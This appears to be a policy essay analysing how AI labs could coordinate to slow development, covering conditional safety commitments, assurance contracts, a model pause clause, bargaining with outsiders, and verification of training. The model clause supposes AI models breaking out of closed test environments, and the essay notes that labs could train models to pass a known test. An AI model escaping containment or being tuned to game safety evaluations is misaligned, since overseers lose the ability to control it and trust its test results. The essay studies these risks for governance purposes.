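*A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet, 2010) shows that conditional promises between two players can support any possible result that gives each player at least as much as it could guarantee itself alone. In this example, a lab can guarantee itself 1, so both labs could agree to be careful all the time and get 3 each. They could also agree that A may go fast a quarter of the time while B is always careful, which would give A 3.25 and B 2.25. The theorem does not determine which of the possible deals the labs will choose.

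These results assume that each side can see whether the other's commitment is real. Suppose B publishes a matching promise but secretly plans to go fast. B gets 4 if A doesn't find out in time, but only 1 if A does, because then both go fast. If the chance of discovery is d, B expects 4 − 3d from cheating and 3 from keeping its promise, so keeping it is better only if d is above one third.

### Promises that wait for each other

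Suppose two labs each promise to stop after the other has stopped. Both can keep this promise forever without stopping. Leaders who say they would slow down if their rivals did can end up in the same position, even if they are all sincere.

The labs can avoid this by choosing a date when both will stop, or an event that an outside body will announce to both at once. One lab could also go first for a short time. Suppose the payoffs in the table build up evenly over a year. If A is careful alone for four weeks, it loses about 0.08 units compared with both labs going fast. If B then joins for the other 48 weeks, A gains about 1.85. Going first is worthwhile if A thinks the chance that B will join is more than about 4%, provided that A can speed up again if B doesn't.

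### What labs have already promised

The oldest of these promises is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which Felstead quotes. In it, OpenAI promised to assist a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI instead of competing with it. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements but wrote that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within the next two years.

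The charter names no outside judge, so OpenAI would decide whether a rival was close enough to AGI, careful enough and ahead. In August 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models were too close to separate on Epoch AI's index, so neither company could have shown which of them should stop. OpenAI kept competing with Anthropic, perhaps because it thought Anthropic was not ahead or not careful enough, or perhaps because it was no longer applying the promise. A rival cannot tell which of these is true, so it cannot work out what it would have to do to qualify.

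Anthropic began with a promise that did not depend on its rivals. According to PC Gamer, it wrote in 2023 that its safety levels implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. But Anthropic had also reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

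It rewrote the policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem, because slowing down alone could let less responsible developers take the lead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, contains three commitments related to competitors:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
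- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong safety argument, it will delay as needed to match or exceed their overall level of protection.
- If it has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could introduce at a similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it. It will not necessarily delay anything to do so.

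None of these commitments requires Anthropic to delay when a careless rival is close behind or when Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing. Suppose it has four relevant competitors and, for each one, an independent 60% chance of getting strong evidence that the competitor is careful. The chance of getting this evidence about all four is only 13%. Rivals could raise that chance by letting outsiders confirm their precautions.

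The definition of "highly capable" also limits the promise. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI systems doing AI research have probably helped double the overall rate of progress. Anthropic clarified in July that it would not count a steady or slowing rate of progress, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as they would have without AI help would therefore not be enough by itself.

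Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision about risk. If they rely heavily on a comparison with rivals' risks to justify going ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve. Rivals can read the public version of Anthropic's risk report, but it comes out only every three to six months, which may be too late for them to respond in a race where a few weeks can matter.

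OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers the opposite case, in which OpenAI may require fewer safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has built or released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. Rivals would learn of the change, but only OpenAI would judge whether the conditions were met. A group of its leaders advises on safeguards, senior management decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

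In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind also said that its own use of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar rules. It described some of its precautions as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do little for society unless others adopted them too. The company did not specify how many developers would have to adopt similar rules or who would decide, so a rival knows only that Google DeepMind might loosen its precautions.

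### Coordinated pausing

These promises are statements by individual companies, and none obliges a rival to respond. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme that would apply to several labs at once. It has five steps:

1. A developer or an outside body tests the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops building and releasing similar models, restricts access to those already in use and does not publish related research.
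3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause the same kinds of work.
4. The developer secures the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards, with outside help if needed.
5. Developers resume only when their models meet agreed safety thresholds. These may be stricter than the thresholds that caused the pause.

The scheme does not specify how dangerous a model must be to fail, or which other models count as similar. A rival could use either gap to argue that the pause did not apply to it.

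Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme.

| Version | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when to resume | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, though the public and whistleblowers can apply pressure | Each developer | Labs can choose easy tests, and profit may matter more to them than criticism |
| Pausing agreement | The other developers, through penalties in a contract | The developers together | A lab can pay the penalty and carry on |
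| Mutual auditor | One auditor that tests every party's models | The auditor | Labs may not trust one body with decisions worth billions of dollars |
| Legal requirement | A regulator with power to impose fines | The regulator | Laws are slow to pass and may not reach foreign developers |

They prefer the mutual auditor to the other private arrangements because every lab would face the same tests. If each lab hired its own auditor, the auditors might disagree about what counted as dangerous. A lab that was behind might also try to trigger a pause to catch up. A legal requirement would give the public more control, but they think labs are more likely to sign a contract than legislators are to pass such a law.

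In a survey cited in the paper, 93% of 51 experts agreed that labs should pause development if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The question did not cover how dangerous a capability would have to be, so experts who agreed might still differ on whether a particular model should trigger a pause.

### Waiting until enough labs have signed

An *assurance contract* binds nobody until enough parties have signed. Crowdfunding websites often charge backers only if a project reaches its target, so backers don't risk paying for a project that never starts. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change similarly took effect only after at least 55 countries had ratified it, including enough industrialised countries to account for at least 55% of industrialised countries' total carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

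Such a contract separates a lab's decision to sign from its decision to slow down. In the example with four rivals, a lab needed to think each of them at least 84% likely to be careful. If the contract requires all five signatures, a lab that expects the others to refuse can still sign, because it can carry on as before until they have all signed. It still has to trust the others to comply once the contract takes effect.

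It is difficult to choose how many labs must sign. If all five must, one refusal stops the agreement. Meta's rejection of industry-wide coordination on safety standards suggests this could happen. If four are enough, each lab may hope the other four will sign while it stays out and goes fast. The contract could require only the labs with the strongest models to sign, but those labs would have to consider how quickly the others could catch up.

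Nobody signing can also be an equilibrium, because a lab gains nothing by signing alone. In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok suggested a solution, the *dominant assurance contract*. If too few labs sign, the organiser pays a bonus to those that did. Suppose all five labs must sign. A lab that signs gets the bonus if another refuses, and gets 3 instead of 1 if all the others sign. Signing is therefore best whatever the others do, and if every lab reasons this way, the organiser never has to pay.

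OpenAI's November proposal for common limits asked other developers to make the same commitment, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), but it did not include a contract of this kind. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* found no mention of any other developer agreeing to Pachocki's version in his essay or in TechCrunch's report on it. OpenAI could make its offer easier to accept by signing a complete text that would bind it only after a stated group of rivals had signed too.

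### A model clause

The following clause combines an assurance contract with a mutual auditor. The figures are illustrative.

1. *Parties.* This agreement takes effect when at least four of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have signed it, including the two with the highest-scoring models.
2. *Trigger.* The parties will jointly appoint an evaluator. A pause begins when the evaluator reports that a party's model has broken out of a closed test environment in at least 5 of 100 runs.
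3. *Pause.* Every party will stop training and using unreleased models that the evaluator rates at least as capable as the failed model, except for safety and security work. The evaluator will not disclose capability scores to other parties.
4. *Duration.* The pause lasts 30 days. The panel described below may extend it twice, by up to 30 days each time.
5. *Judge.* A party may dispute the trigger within two days. A panel of three experts with no financial interest in any party will rule within ten days of the dispute, and may order a new test with more runs. The pause continues until it rules.
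6. *Resumption.* All parties may resume on the same day, once the failed model has been corrected and breaks out in no more than 4 of 400 new runs. When the pause reaches its time limit, the others may resume, but the failed model stays paused until it passes.
7. *Exit.* A party may leave with 60 days' notice, but not during a pause. If the panel finds that a party has broken the pause, or that an outsider has released a more capable model than any party's, the other parties may resume at once.

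The time limit gives a lab a reason to hide a failure, because a lab that can't fix its model will eventually fall behind. But without a limit, one lab's slow repairs could hold up every other lab indefinitely, which would make them less willing to sign.

The clause makes joining less risky because it releases the parties if an outsider overtakes them. It also means the pause may end just when competition is strongest. To keep the pause going, the parties would have to bring the outsider into the agreement or persuade governments to restrict it.

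### When a party disputes the trigger

Suppose the evaluator reports that lab B's model broke out in 6 of 100 runs, and all the parties pause. The next day, B disputes the result, saying two of the breakouts happened only after the evaluator had set up the test incorrectly.

B has little to gain from a false complaint, since it has to pause while the panel considers the case. If B could keep working during a ten-day dispute, it would make about 0.4 points of progress at the rate Epoch AI measured, or half the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI in August. The other parties lose up to twelve days if the complaint is justified, but none of them gains an advantage over the others.

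The panel agrees with B about both runs, which leaves 4 breakouts in 98 runs. That rate is just below 5%, but the sample is too small to settle the question. A model that breaks out 4% of the time would reach 5 breakouts in 37% of 100-run tests. The panel therefore orders 400 new runs and sets the limit at 20 breakouts. A model with the 4% rate would then fail less than one time in five, while a model that breaks out 10% of the time would almost always fail.

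If B's model breaks out in 14 of the new runs, the panel ends the pause for everyone, but if it breaks out in 27, the pause continues. B might then argue that breaking out of a test environment does not prove a model is dangerous outside one. The panel can reject this argument because the trigger is a number of breakouts. If the clause had referred to "sufficiently dangerous" behaviour, the panel would have had to decide what the parties meant by that.

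However, an exact trigger is easier to cheat, because B could train its next model for this particular test. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to keep changing the test environments, and the parties would have to accept tests they had not seen in advance.

B could also ignore the ruling. Alaga and Schuett point out that in many jurisdictions it is difficult or impossible to force a company to honor a contract, so a lab may decide to pay the penalty instead. Under the model clause, the other parties could then resume, so B would get ahead only while it could hide what it was doing.

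### Do conditional promises lower everyone's standards?

Critics worry that a lab will use a rival's carelessness as an excuse for its own. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, but several labs could each make the same judgement about their own changes. Suppose one careless developer has raised the yearly risk of a serious accident to 20%, and four other labs each add one percentage point by loosening their safeguards. Each lab can call its own increase small, but together they raise the risk to 24%.

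The usual reply is that labs did not keep their unconditional promises either, and Anthropic's history gives this some support. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for AI research. Crossing it would have obliged the company to identify the main risks of models pursuing the wrong goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic also admitted that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and depended too much on subjective judgement. Two weeks later, it replaced the policy that contained the threshold. GovAI notes that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had reached a threshold, because doing so could force it to pause.

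But Anthropic withdrew its promise over a situation that it acknowledged had not yet happened, in which one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong safeguards. The withdrawal shows that a company can abandon a voluntary promise, but not that this promise would have failed if Anthropic had kept it. A company can just as easily withdraw a conditional promise in its own policy.

Fixed promises can also have some effect. OpenAI's framework requires it to halt further development of a model with critical cyber capabilities until it has specified suitable safeguards. When OpenAI thought in August 2026 that Astra might have reached that level, it paused a significant amount of related work and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. But the pause was partial and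 followed the July attack, and OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the promise mattered.

The criticism applies most strongly to promises that only allow a lab to loosen its standards and let the lab itself judge when. OpenAI's clause is one of these, although its conditions limit how far the company can go. Anthropic's policy can require it to be more careful when its rivals are, and keeps some protections regardless of what rivals do. A joint contract could go further by setting a minimum level of care for every party and letting an outsider judge the rest.

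Labs can still do more than their promises require. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remained free to pause whenever it thought pausing was appropriate, and in November it voluntarily delayed training a new model for six weeks. But because it had not promised the delay, its rivals could not have planned their own delays around it.

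## Bargaining between leaders, followers and outsiders

### What each lab gets without a deal

Labs will sign even a well-written clause only if each expects to do better by signing than by refusing. A party's *disagreement point* is what it gets if talks fail. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash set out conditions that a reasonable bargain should meet, and showed that the only deal that meets them all is the one that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their disagreement points. If they can divide the total value freely, each gets its disagreement point plus half of the value the deal adds.

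Suppose a leader would get 60 units and a follower 20 if they kept racing. A pacing agreement would prevent accidents and let them share the cost of tests, raising the total from 80 to 100. If they split the extra 20 units equally, the leader gets 70 and the follower 30. Splitting the whole 100 equally would give the leader only 50, less than it would get by racing, so it would refuse.

This gives labs a reason to race before they negotiate. If the leader first takes business worth 10 units from the follower, their disagreement points become 70 and 10, and the split becomes 80 and 20.

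A lab also gets better terms if it loses less from delay than the other side does. In a bargaining model that Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two sides take turns making offers, and each loses something with every round of delay. If the follower loses three times as much per round as the leader, the leader gets about three quarters of the value the deal adds. In the first example, the leader would then get 75 and the follower 25.

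A lab that has to show investors a new model before its next funding round cannot easily wait through a long negotiation or a long pause. Google DeepMind and Meta can draw on large advertising businesses during long talks. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Anthropic had made a profit for two consecutive quarters by September. Chinese developers depend more on investors. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that the six leading Chinese developers together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

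The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted by Willison (2026), points out that labs recoup much of a model's training cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up. If that period lasts 26 weeks, a lab that holds back a finished model for six weeks while its rivals continue may lose almost a quarter of the period. If all the labs delay together, each keeps its full period of sales but still has to pay its staff and lenders during the delay.

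### Freezes and ceilings

Leaders and followers also prefer different kinds of limit. Suppose the leader scores 160 on Epoch AI's index and the follower is 13 weeks behind, at 156.5. Both normally gain 14 points a year. The table shows what each would score after a year under four rules.

| Rule | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 174 | 170.5 | 3.5 |
| Both freeze | 160 | 156.5 | 3.5 |
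| Both work at half speed | 167 | 163.5 | 3.5 |
| Neither may pass 162 | 162 | 162 | 0 |

A freeze favours the leader, because customers who want the strongest model keep coming to it. Halving both labs' speed also favours the leader. The gap in points stays the same, but the follower needs 26 weeks instead of 13 to reach the leader's current level. A common ceiling favours the follower, which can keep improving after the leader has to stop. If the ceiling is 162, the leader reaches it after about seven weeks and the follower after about 20, and they are level from then on.

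The two labs could compromise by accepting a ceiling and letting the leader resume first. A head start of six or seven weeks would restore about half of the leader's original lead.

### How long the leaders could wait

If a lab 13 weeks ahead of its rival pauses alone for six weeks, its lead shrinks to seven weeks. If the rival pauses for the same six weeks, the lead stays at 13 weeks, but developers outside the agreement gain six weeks on both. By Epoch AI's figures for August 2026, Moonshot was about 19 weeks behind Anthropic, so a six-week pause by all the American labs would have cut that gap to about 13 weeks.

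How long the parties can pause together depends on how far behind the strongest outsider is and how much of their lead they want to keep. Amodei wrote in November that the American lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker. Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026) reports that a US Commerce Department analysis put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap at only two to three months. The table assumes the parties want to keep a 13-week lead.

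| Estimate | Outsiders' lag | Longest joint pause |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, upper figure | 12 months | 39 weeks |
| Commerce Department, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | 22 weeks |
| Epoch AI, Chinese models, average since 2023 | 7 months | 17 weeks |
| Amodei, lower figure | 6 months | 13 weeks |
| Epoch AI, open-weight models, average since January 2026 | 4 months | 4 weeks |
| Asia Society | 2–3 months | None |

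Amodei said the lead is rarely larger than his figures, so the American labs would rarely have 39 weeks available. Epoch AI's two averages suggest between four and 17 weeks. The parties can use this time only once. If they work at half speed instead of stopping, they lose one week to outsiders every two weeks, so 17 available weeks would last 34 weeks.

The 13-week lead is only an assumption, because nobody has settled how large a lead is enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, GovAI researcher Zilan Qian recounts asking people in Washington this question and getting no clear answer, though the implicit one seemed to be "the larger, the better". If the lead that politicians want grows whenever the actual lead does, no lead will ever be large enough for the parties to pause.

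### If outsiders depend on the leaders

These calculations assume that outsiders keep their own pace whatever the leaders do. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese developers would slow down too. It compares them to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. Chinese developers train on the answers of American models, copy methods that American labs have already shown to work, and buy specialised training data once its price has fallen.

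The article cites an estimate by IFP, an American think tank, that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which by itself should put them about 13 months ahead. IFP thinks distillation cuts that lead by about half. Little evidence supports this estimate, and ChinaTalk notes that other estimates vary a good deal.

Suppose outsiders lose half a week of progress for every week the leaders lose. A six-week joint pause then shortens the parties' lead by only three weeks, and the 17 weeks in the table become 34.

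The effect also depends on what the leaders hold back. If they train new models as usual but release them six months later, Chinese developers have to wait six months longer for something to copy, so the gap may hardly change. But this would not slow AI progress inside the labs, which already use their models to help build the next ones. If the leaders instead train with less computing power or use less AI in their research, ChinaTalk expects them to lose some but not all of their lead.

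American labs are trying to stop outsiders from distilling their models. If they succeed, outsiders will be slower but also more independent. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese labs would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work at all. With a 13-month gap, the parties could pause for 43 weeks and still be 13 weeks ahead, even if outsiders did not slow down. However, the gap would take time to grow that large.

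### Why labs can miss a deal they would both prefer

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why countries fight when they could divide what they are fighting over and avoid the losses of a war. His three explanations also apply to labs.

Private information can prevent a deal that would leave both labs better off. Each lab knows how good its unreleased models are, and gets better terms if its rivals overestimate them. Suppose a leader believes it has a 70% chance of winning a prize worth 100 units, while a follower believes its own chance is 50%. If racing costs each of them 8 units, the leader will accept no less than 62 and the follower no less than 42. These demands add up to 104, more than the prize is worth, so the labs race and waste 16 units between them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points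 out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two countries could go to war with each expecting to win. Labs can misjudge each other for the same reason.

*Inability to commit.* In the first example, the leader and the follower agreed to split 100 units into 70 and 30. If the agreement includes a common ceiling, the follower catches up. Each lab could then get 40 by racing, so the follower can demand a new split of 50 each. A leader that expects this will reject the agreement and race for 60 instead. Both labs would gain if the follower could commit to the original split, but labs can withdraw their promises, as Anthropic did when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026.

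*Indivisible prizes.* Two labs can share revenue, but they cannot both be first to build an AI that gives its owner lasting control over everyone else. Donald Trump seems to see the prize this way. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes him saying "whoever wins AI wins". Fearon thought indivisibility was the least important of his three causes of war, because the winner can usually compensate the loser. Compensation may not work if a lab thinks its rival would misuse such power, since no payment would make up for that.

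The size of the prize matters even when the parties can divide it. The New Indian Express article *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes how researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, modeled a two-player race. In their model, a larger advantage for the winner reduces the range of situations in which an agreement is rational more than any other factor does. Leaders who describe AI as a contest with one winner may therefore make a deal harder to reach.

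### What could bring in a reluctant lab

A lab that would lose by joining an agreement may still join if the others pay it. Suppose it expects a payoff of 30 units outside the agreement and 24 inside, and the other parties would gain 15 in total if it joined. Any payment between 6 and 15 units leaves everyone better off. Economists call this a *side payment*, and it can take forms other than money.

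| Offer | What the reluctant lab gains | What the other parties risk |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Machines for its products or safety work | It may use them to train stronger models |
| Access to stronger models | Better products without a new training run | Distillation |
| Safety research | Cheaper and faster precautions | Some methods also make models more capable |
| Staggered releases | A period with the newest model on the market | Trouble with competition law |
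| A later start | Time to catch up before the limits apply | A smaller lead |

The leader can most easily spare computing power during a pause, when some of its training machines would otherwise stand idle. It also gives up little by sharing safety research, because it can still use the research itself, but this may not persuade a lab whose main aim is to catch up. Starting the limits later for that lab would help it more. A follower 13 weeks behind would narrow the gap to seven weeks if its limits began six weeks after the leader's.

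Staggered releases would suit labs that depend on sales in the first months after a release. Three labs that each release a model every 24 weeks could space their releases eight weeks apart, so that each has the newest model for eight weeks at a time.

Compensating a lab in instalments would let the other parties stop if it broke the agreement. But any compensation gives labs a reason to seem more reluctant to join than they are. A follower that would have joined for nothing may hold out for computing power, and the others cannot easily tell whether it is bluffing.

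The parties can also try to make refusal less attractive. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes Amodei calling regulation the most effective method of pacing because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". If the reluctant lab expected a law to impose similar limits soon, its payoff outside the agreement might fall from 30 to 20, in which case it would join without being paid.

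### The labs that stayed out

Zuckerberg implied in September 2026 that the industry did not need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. In an essay the month before, he had stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", as Rendall and colleagues note.

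Zuckerberg may believe that each company should manage its own risks, but Meta also had reason to hold out for better terms. In August, its best model was about seven months behind Anthropic's on Epoch AI's index, so a freeze would have kept it well behind.

Chinese developers have shown little interest in slowing down either. NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month* reports that they released 16 models in one month while Amodei was calling for a slowdown. A DeepSeek engineer rejected the idea because he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable. A promise by the American companies to slow down would not address his worry about what they would do with their lead. Guaranteed access to their models might reassure him more.

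Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, called Amodei's position contradictory. Amodei accepts that a global slowdown would need China's cooperation, but also wants to restrict its access to chips and widen America's lead. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, but these aims are in tension. Restrictions leave China worse off without a deal, which may make a deal more attractive to it, but they also give China reason to suspect that the United States would use a deal to stay ahead.

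### Would restraint hand the lead to China?

Trump opposes a slowdown because he thinks the United States must not lose its lead. David Sacks, quoted by 80,000 Hours, said the country was "only six to nine months ahead of China", so "every month counts". This is a serious objection to a long pause by American labs alone. It is weaker against a pause of a few weeks, or if Chinese progress depends heavily on American models.

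Amodei's main reply is that America should widen its lead first, by keeping advanced chips from China, stopping smuggling and preventing distillation. He believes these measures would increase the lead significantly over the next three to five years. Anthropic has likewise argued that America's task is "largely to avoid squandering our advantage".

Critics doubt that these measures would be enough. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Chinese companies can rent American chips in data centres in Southeast Asia, and that China could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths. Asia Society notes that the gap narrowed while the United States was tightening its controls, though it might have narrowed faster without them. In the KU Leuven model, a trailing country that sprints while the leader pauses will stop if it comes to expect more harm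 from a catastrophe, but not if it has fewer chips. This suggests that showing China evidence of dangerous incidents could help an agreement more than withholding chips would.

Amodei also wants governments to negotiate. Huamani and Chan report that he would start with a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage.

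The US and Chinese governments have begun with easier subjects. According to Axios, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that the two countries would set up a protocol for AI safety, but that this was possible only because the United States was ahead. Amodei has since welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

Other replies question whether China is such a close competitor. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that an American sprint could provoke it to start. Qian argues that people overrate China's other advantages. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but does not have enough advanced chips to use the extra power for AI.

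Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules would set America back too little to decide the race. This is a good defence of rules that require companies to publish how their models should behave, but a pause of several months would set America back much more.

thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined. If he would, China is the main obstacle and negotiations could remove it. If he would not, China's agreement would leave his other objections in place, including the benefits he expects from AI.

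### More parties, their investors and cloud companies

Two labs have one relationship to manage, five labs have ten, and the nine developers in Epoch AI's table have 36. Each extra party can also hold out for a larger share. If an agreement between five labs would add 20 units of value and each lab demands 5 to sign, the demands total 25 and the deal fails, although an equal split would have given each lab 4. Two leading labs could agree more easily, but they would leave more outsiders free to catch up.

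Investors can make an agreement harder to sign. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide, warns of private lawsuits and of directors' *fiduciary duties*, their legal duties to the company and its shareholders. A shareholder might sue if a pause lost the company customers. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh its public mission against profit, but its investors can still sell their shares. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an article hostile to the company, values it at about $1.5 trillion at listing. At that value, a 1% fall in the share price would cost shareholders about $15 billion. OpenAI, by contrast, said in September that it would not list its shares in 2026 while it continued its safety work.

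Investors with large stakes in several labs may welcome a deal that slows them all, while those who have invested only in a follower may want that lab to keep going until it catches up.

Labs also have contracts with the cloud companies that supply their computing power. Suppose a lab has promised to pay $1 billion a month for machines it uses for training. A six-week pause in training would waste about $1.4 billion, unless the lab could use the machines to serve customers or the cloud company agreed to postpone the payments. Some cloud companies also compete with the labs they supply, as Google does with Anthropic through Gemini. Anthropic might therefore need Google to postpone payments so that it could afford a pause Google had refused to join.

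## Checking that rivals keep an agreement

Once labs have agreed on terms, each needs to know whether the others are keeping them. How good the checks must be depends on what a lab gains by cheating, what it loses if caught, and how long the labs expect the race to last.

### How much checking a deal needs

In this example, the labs play the earlier prisoner's dilemma every quarter. Two careful labs get 3 each, a lab that secretly goes fast against a careful rival gets 4, and two fast labs get 1 each. If either lab catches the other cheating, both go fast from then on. The chance each quarter of catching a lab that cheats is q, and the *discount factor*, δ, is what one unit of payoff next quarter is worth to a lab today.

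A lab that cheats for one quarter gains 1 unit. With probability q its rival finds out, and the cheating lab then gets 1 instead of 3 in every later quarter. Those losses are worth 2δ/(1 − δ) today. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when q × 2δ/(1 − δ) is at least 1, that is, when δ is at least 1/(1 + 2q). This minimum δ is 0.33 if discovery is certain, 0.67 if the chance of discovery is one in four, and 0.83 if it is one in ten.

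Discovering a violation matters only if the other labs can still punish it. Suppose δ is 0.95, but each quarter there is a 20% chance that one lab gets so far ahead that the others can no longer punish it. A lab then gives next quarter's payoffs a weight of 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76, and q must be at least about 0.16. The table shows how the requirement grows.

| Chance per quarter that the race ends | Effective discount factor | Chance of catching a cheat that the deal needs |
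|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.95 | 3% |
| 20% | 0.76 | 16% |
| 40% | 0.57 | 38% |
| 60% | 0.38 | 82% |
| 70% | 0.29 | Even 100% is not enough |

The checks therefore have to improve as labs come to believe that a decisive capability is nearer. If they put the chance of it arriving in a given quarter above 65%, even certain detection would not deter cheating, because the punishment would probably come too late. Labs would then need something that prevents cheating, such as a regulator with the power to stop a training run. Because labs act on these beliefs, a lab leader who tells the public that superintelligence is months away also gives rivals a reason to break their agreements.

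The table is optimistic in assuming that cheating does not help a lab win. Suppose the winner also gets a prize of 20 units, and a lab that cheats wins 75% of the time instead of 50%. With a 20% chance that the race ends, cheating for one quarter now gains 2 units instead of 1, and the required q doubles to 0.32.

False alarms also raise the required q. If a mistaken accusation ends the deal in 5% of quarters, q must rise from 0.16 to about 0.23, because an honest lab can expect less future benefit from the deal. An appeal panel like the one in the model clause can reduce this problem. A fine of 10 units for discovered cheating, on top of losing the deal, would lower the required q to about 0.07.

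### What rivals and inspectors can see

Labs can check some parts of each other's work far more easily than others. The table starts with the easier ones.

| Activity | Main evidence | How a lab could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Data centres, power use, chip purchases | Splitting a run or renting machines through another company |
| Releases | Anyone can use the product | Releasing to a few selected customers |
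| Staffing | Job adverts, professional profiles, recruits from rivals | Changing job titles but not the work |
| Spending | Audited accounts, if the company is listed | Combining safety and capability costs |
| Algorithmic progress | Model performance, months later | Not publishing |
| Internal use of models | Internal logs | Calling the work safety research |
| Small experiments | Internal logs | Running them alongside ordinary work |

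Rivals therefore can't check a waiting period from outside, and a compute cap leaves out the algorithms and small experiments that they see least.

Agreements are also easier to check if their terms depend on facts such as dates, access records and amounts of computing power, rather than on judgments of risk. An inspector with access to the logs can establish whether researchers used a new model during a 14-day wait. Establishing that the model is safe is much harder. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the test settings.

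### Research on verifying training

The best-developed proposals concern large training runs. Under the one in Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a full record of each run, including the data, code and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, match the fingerprints to the runs the developer had declared, and repeat short stretches of training to check that the records were genuine.

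Random sampling works well against large violations. If a secret run used 5% of a lab's chips, a sample of 50 chips would include at least one of them 92% of the time. If it used 0.5%, the chance would fall to 22%. The method also depends on inspectors knowing where all the chips are and on owners being unable to tamper with them.

Records of training may be forged. In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed *proof-of-learning*, in which a developer saves intermediate versions of a model to prove that it did the training it claims. Other researchers soon found ways to fake such proofs. In 2023 Jia co-wrote a paper titled *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think*.

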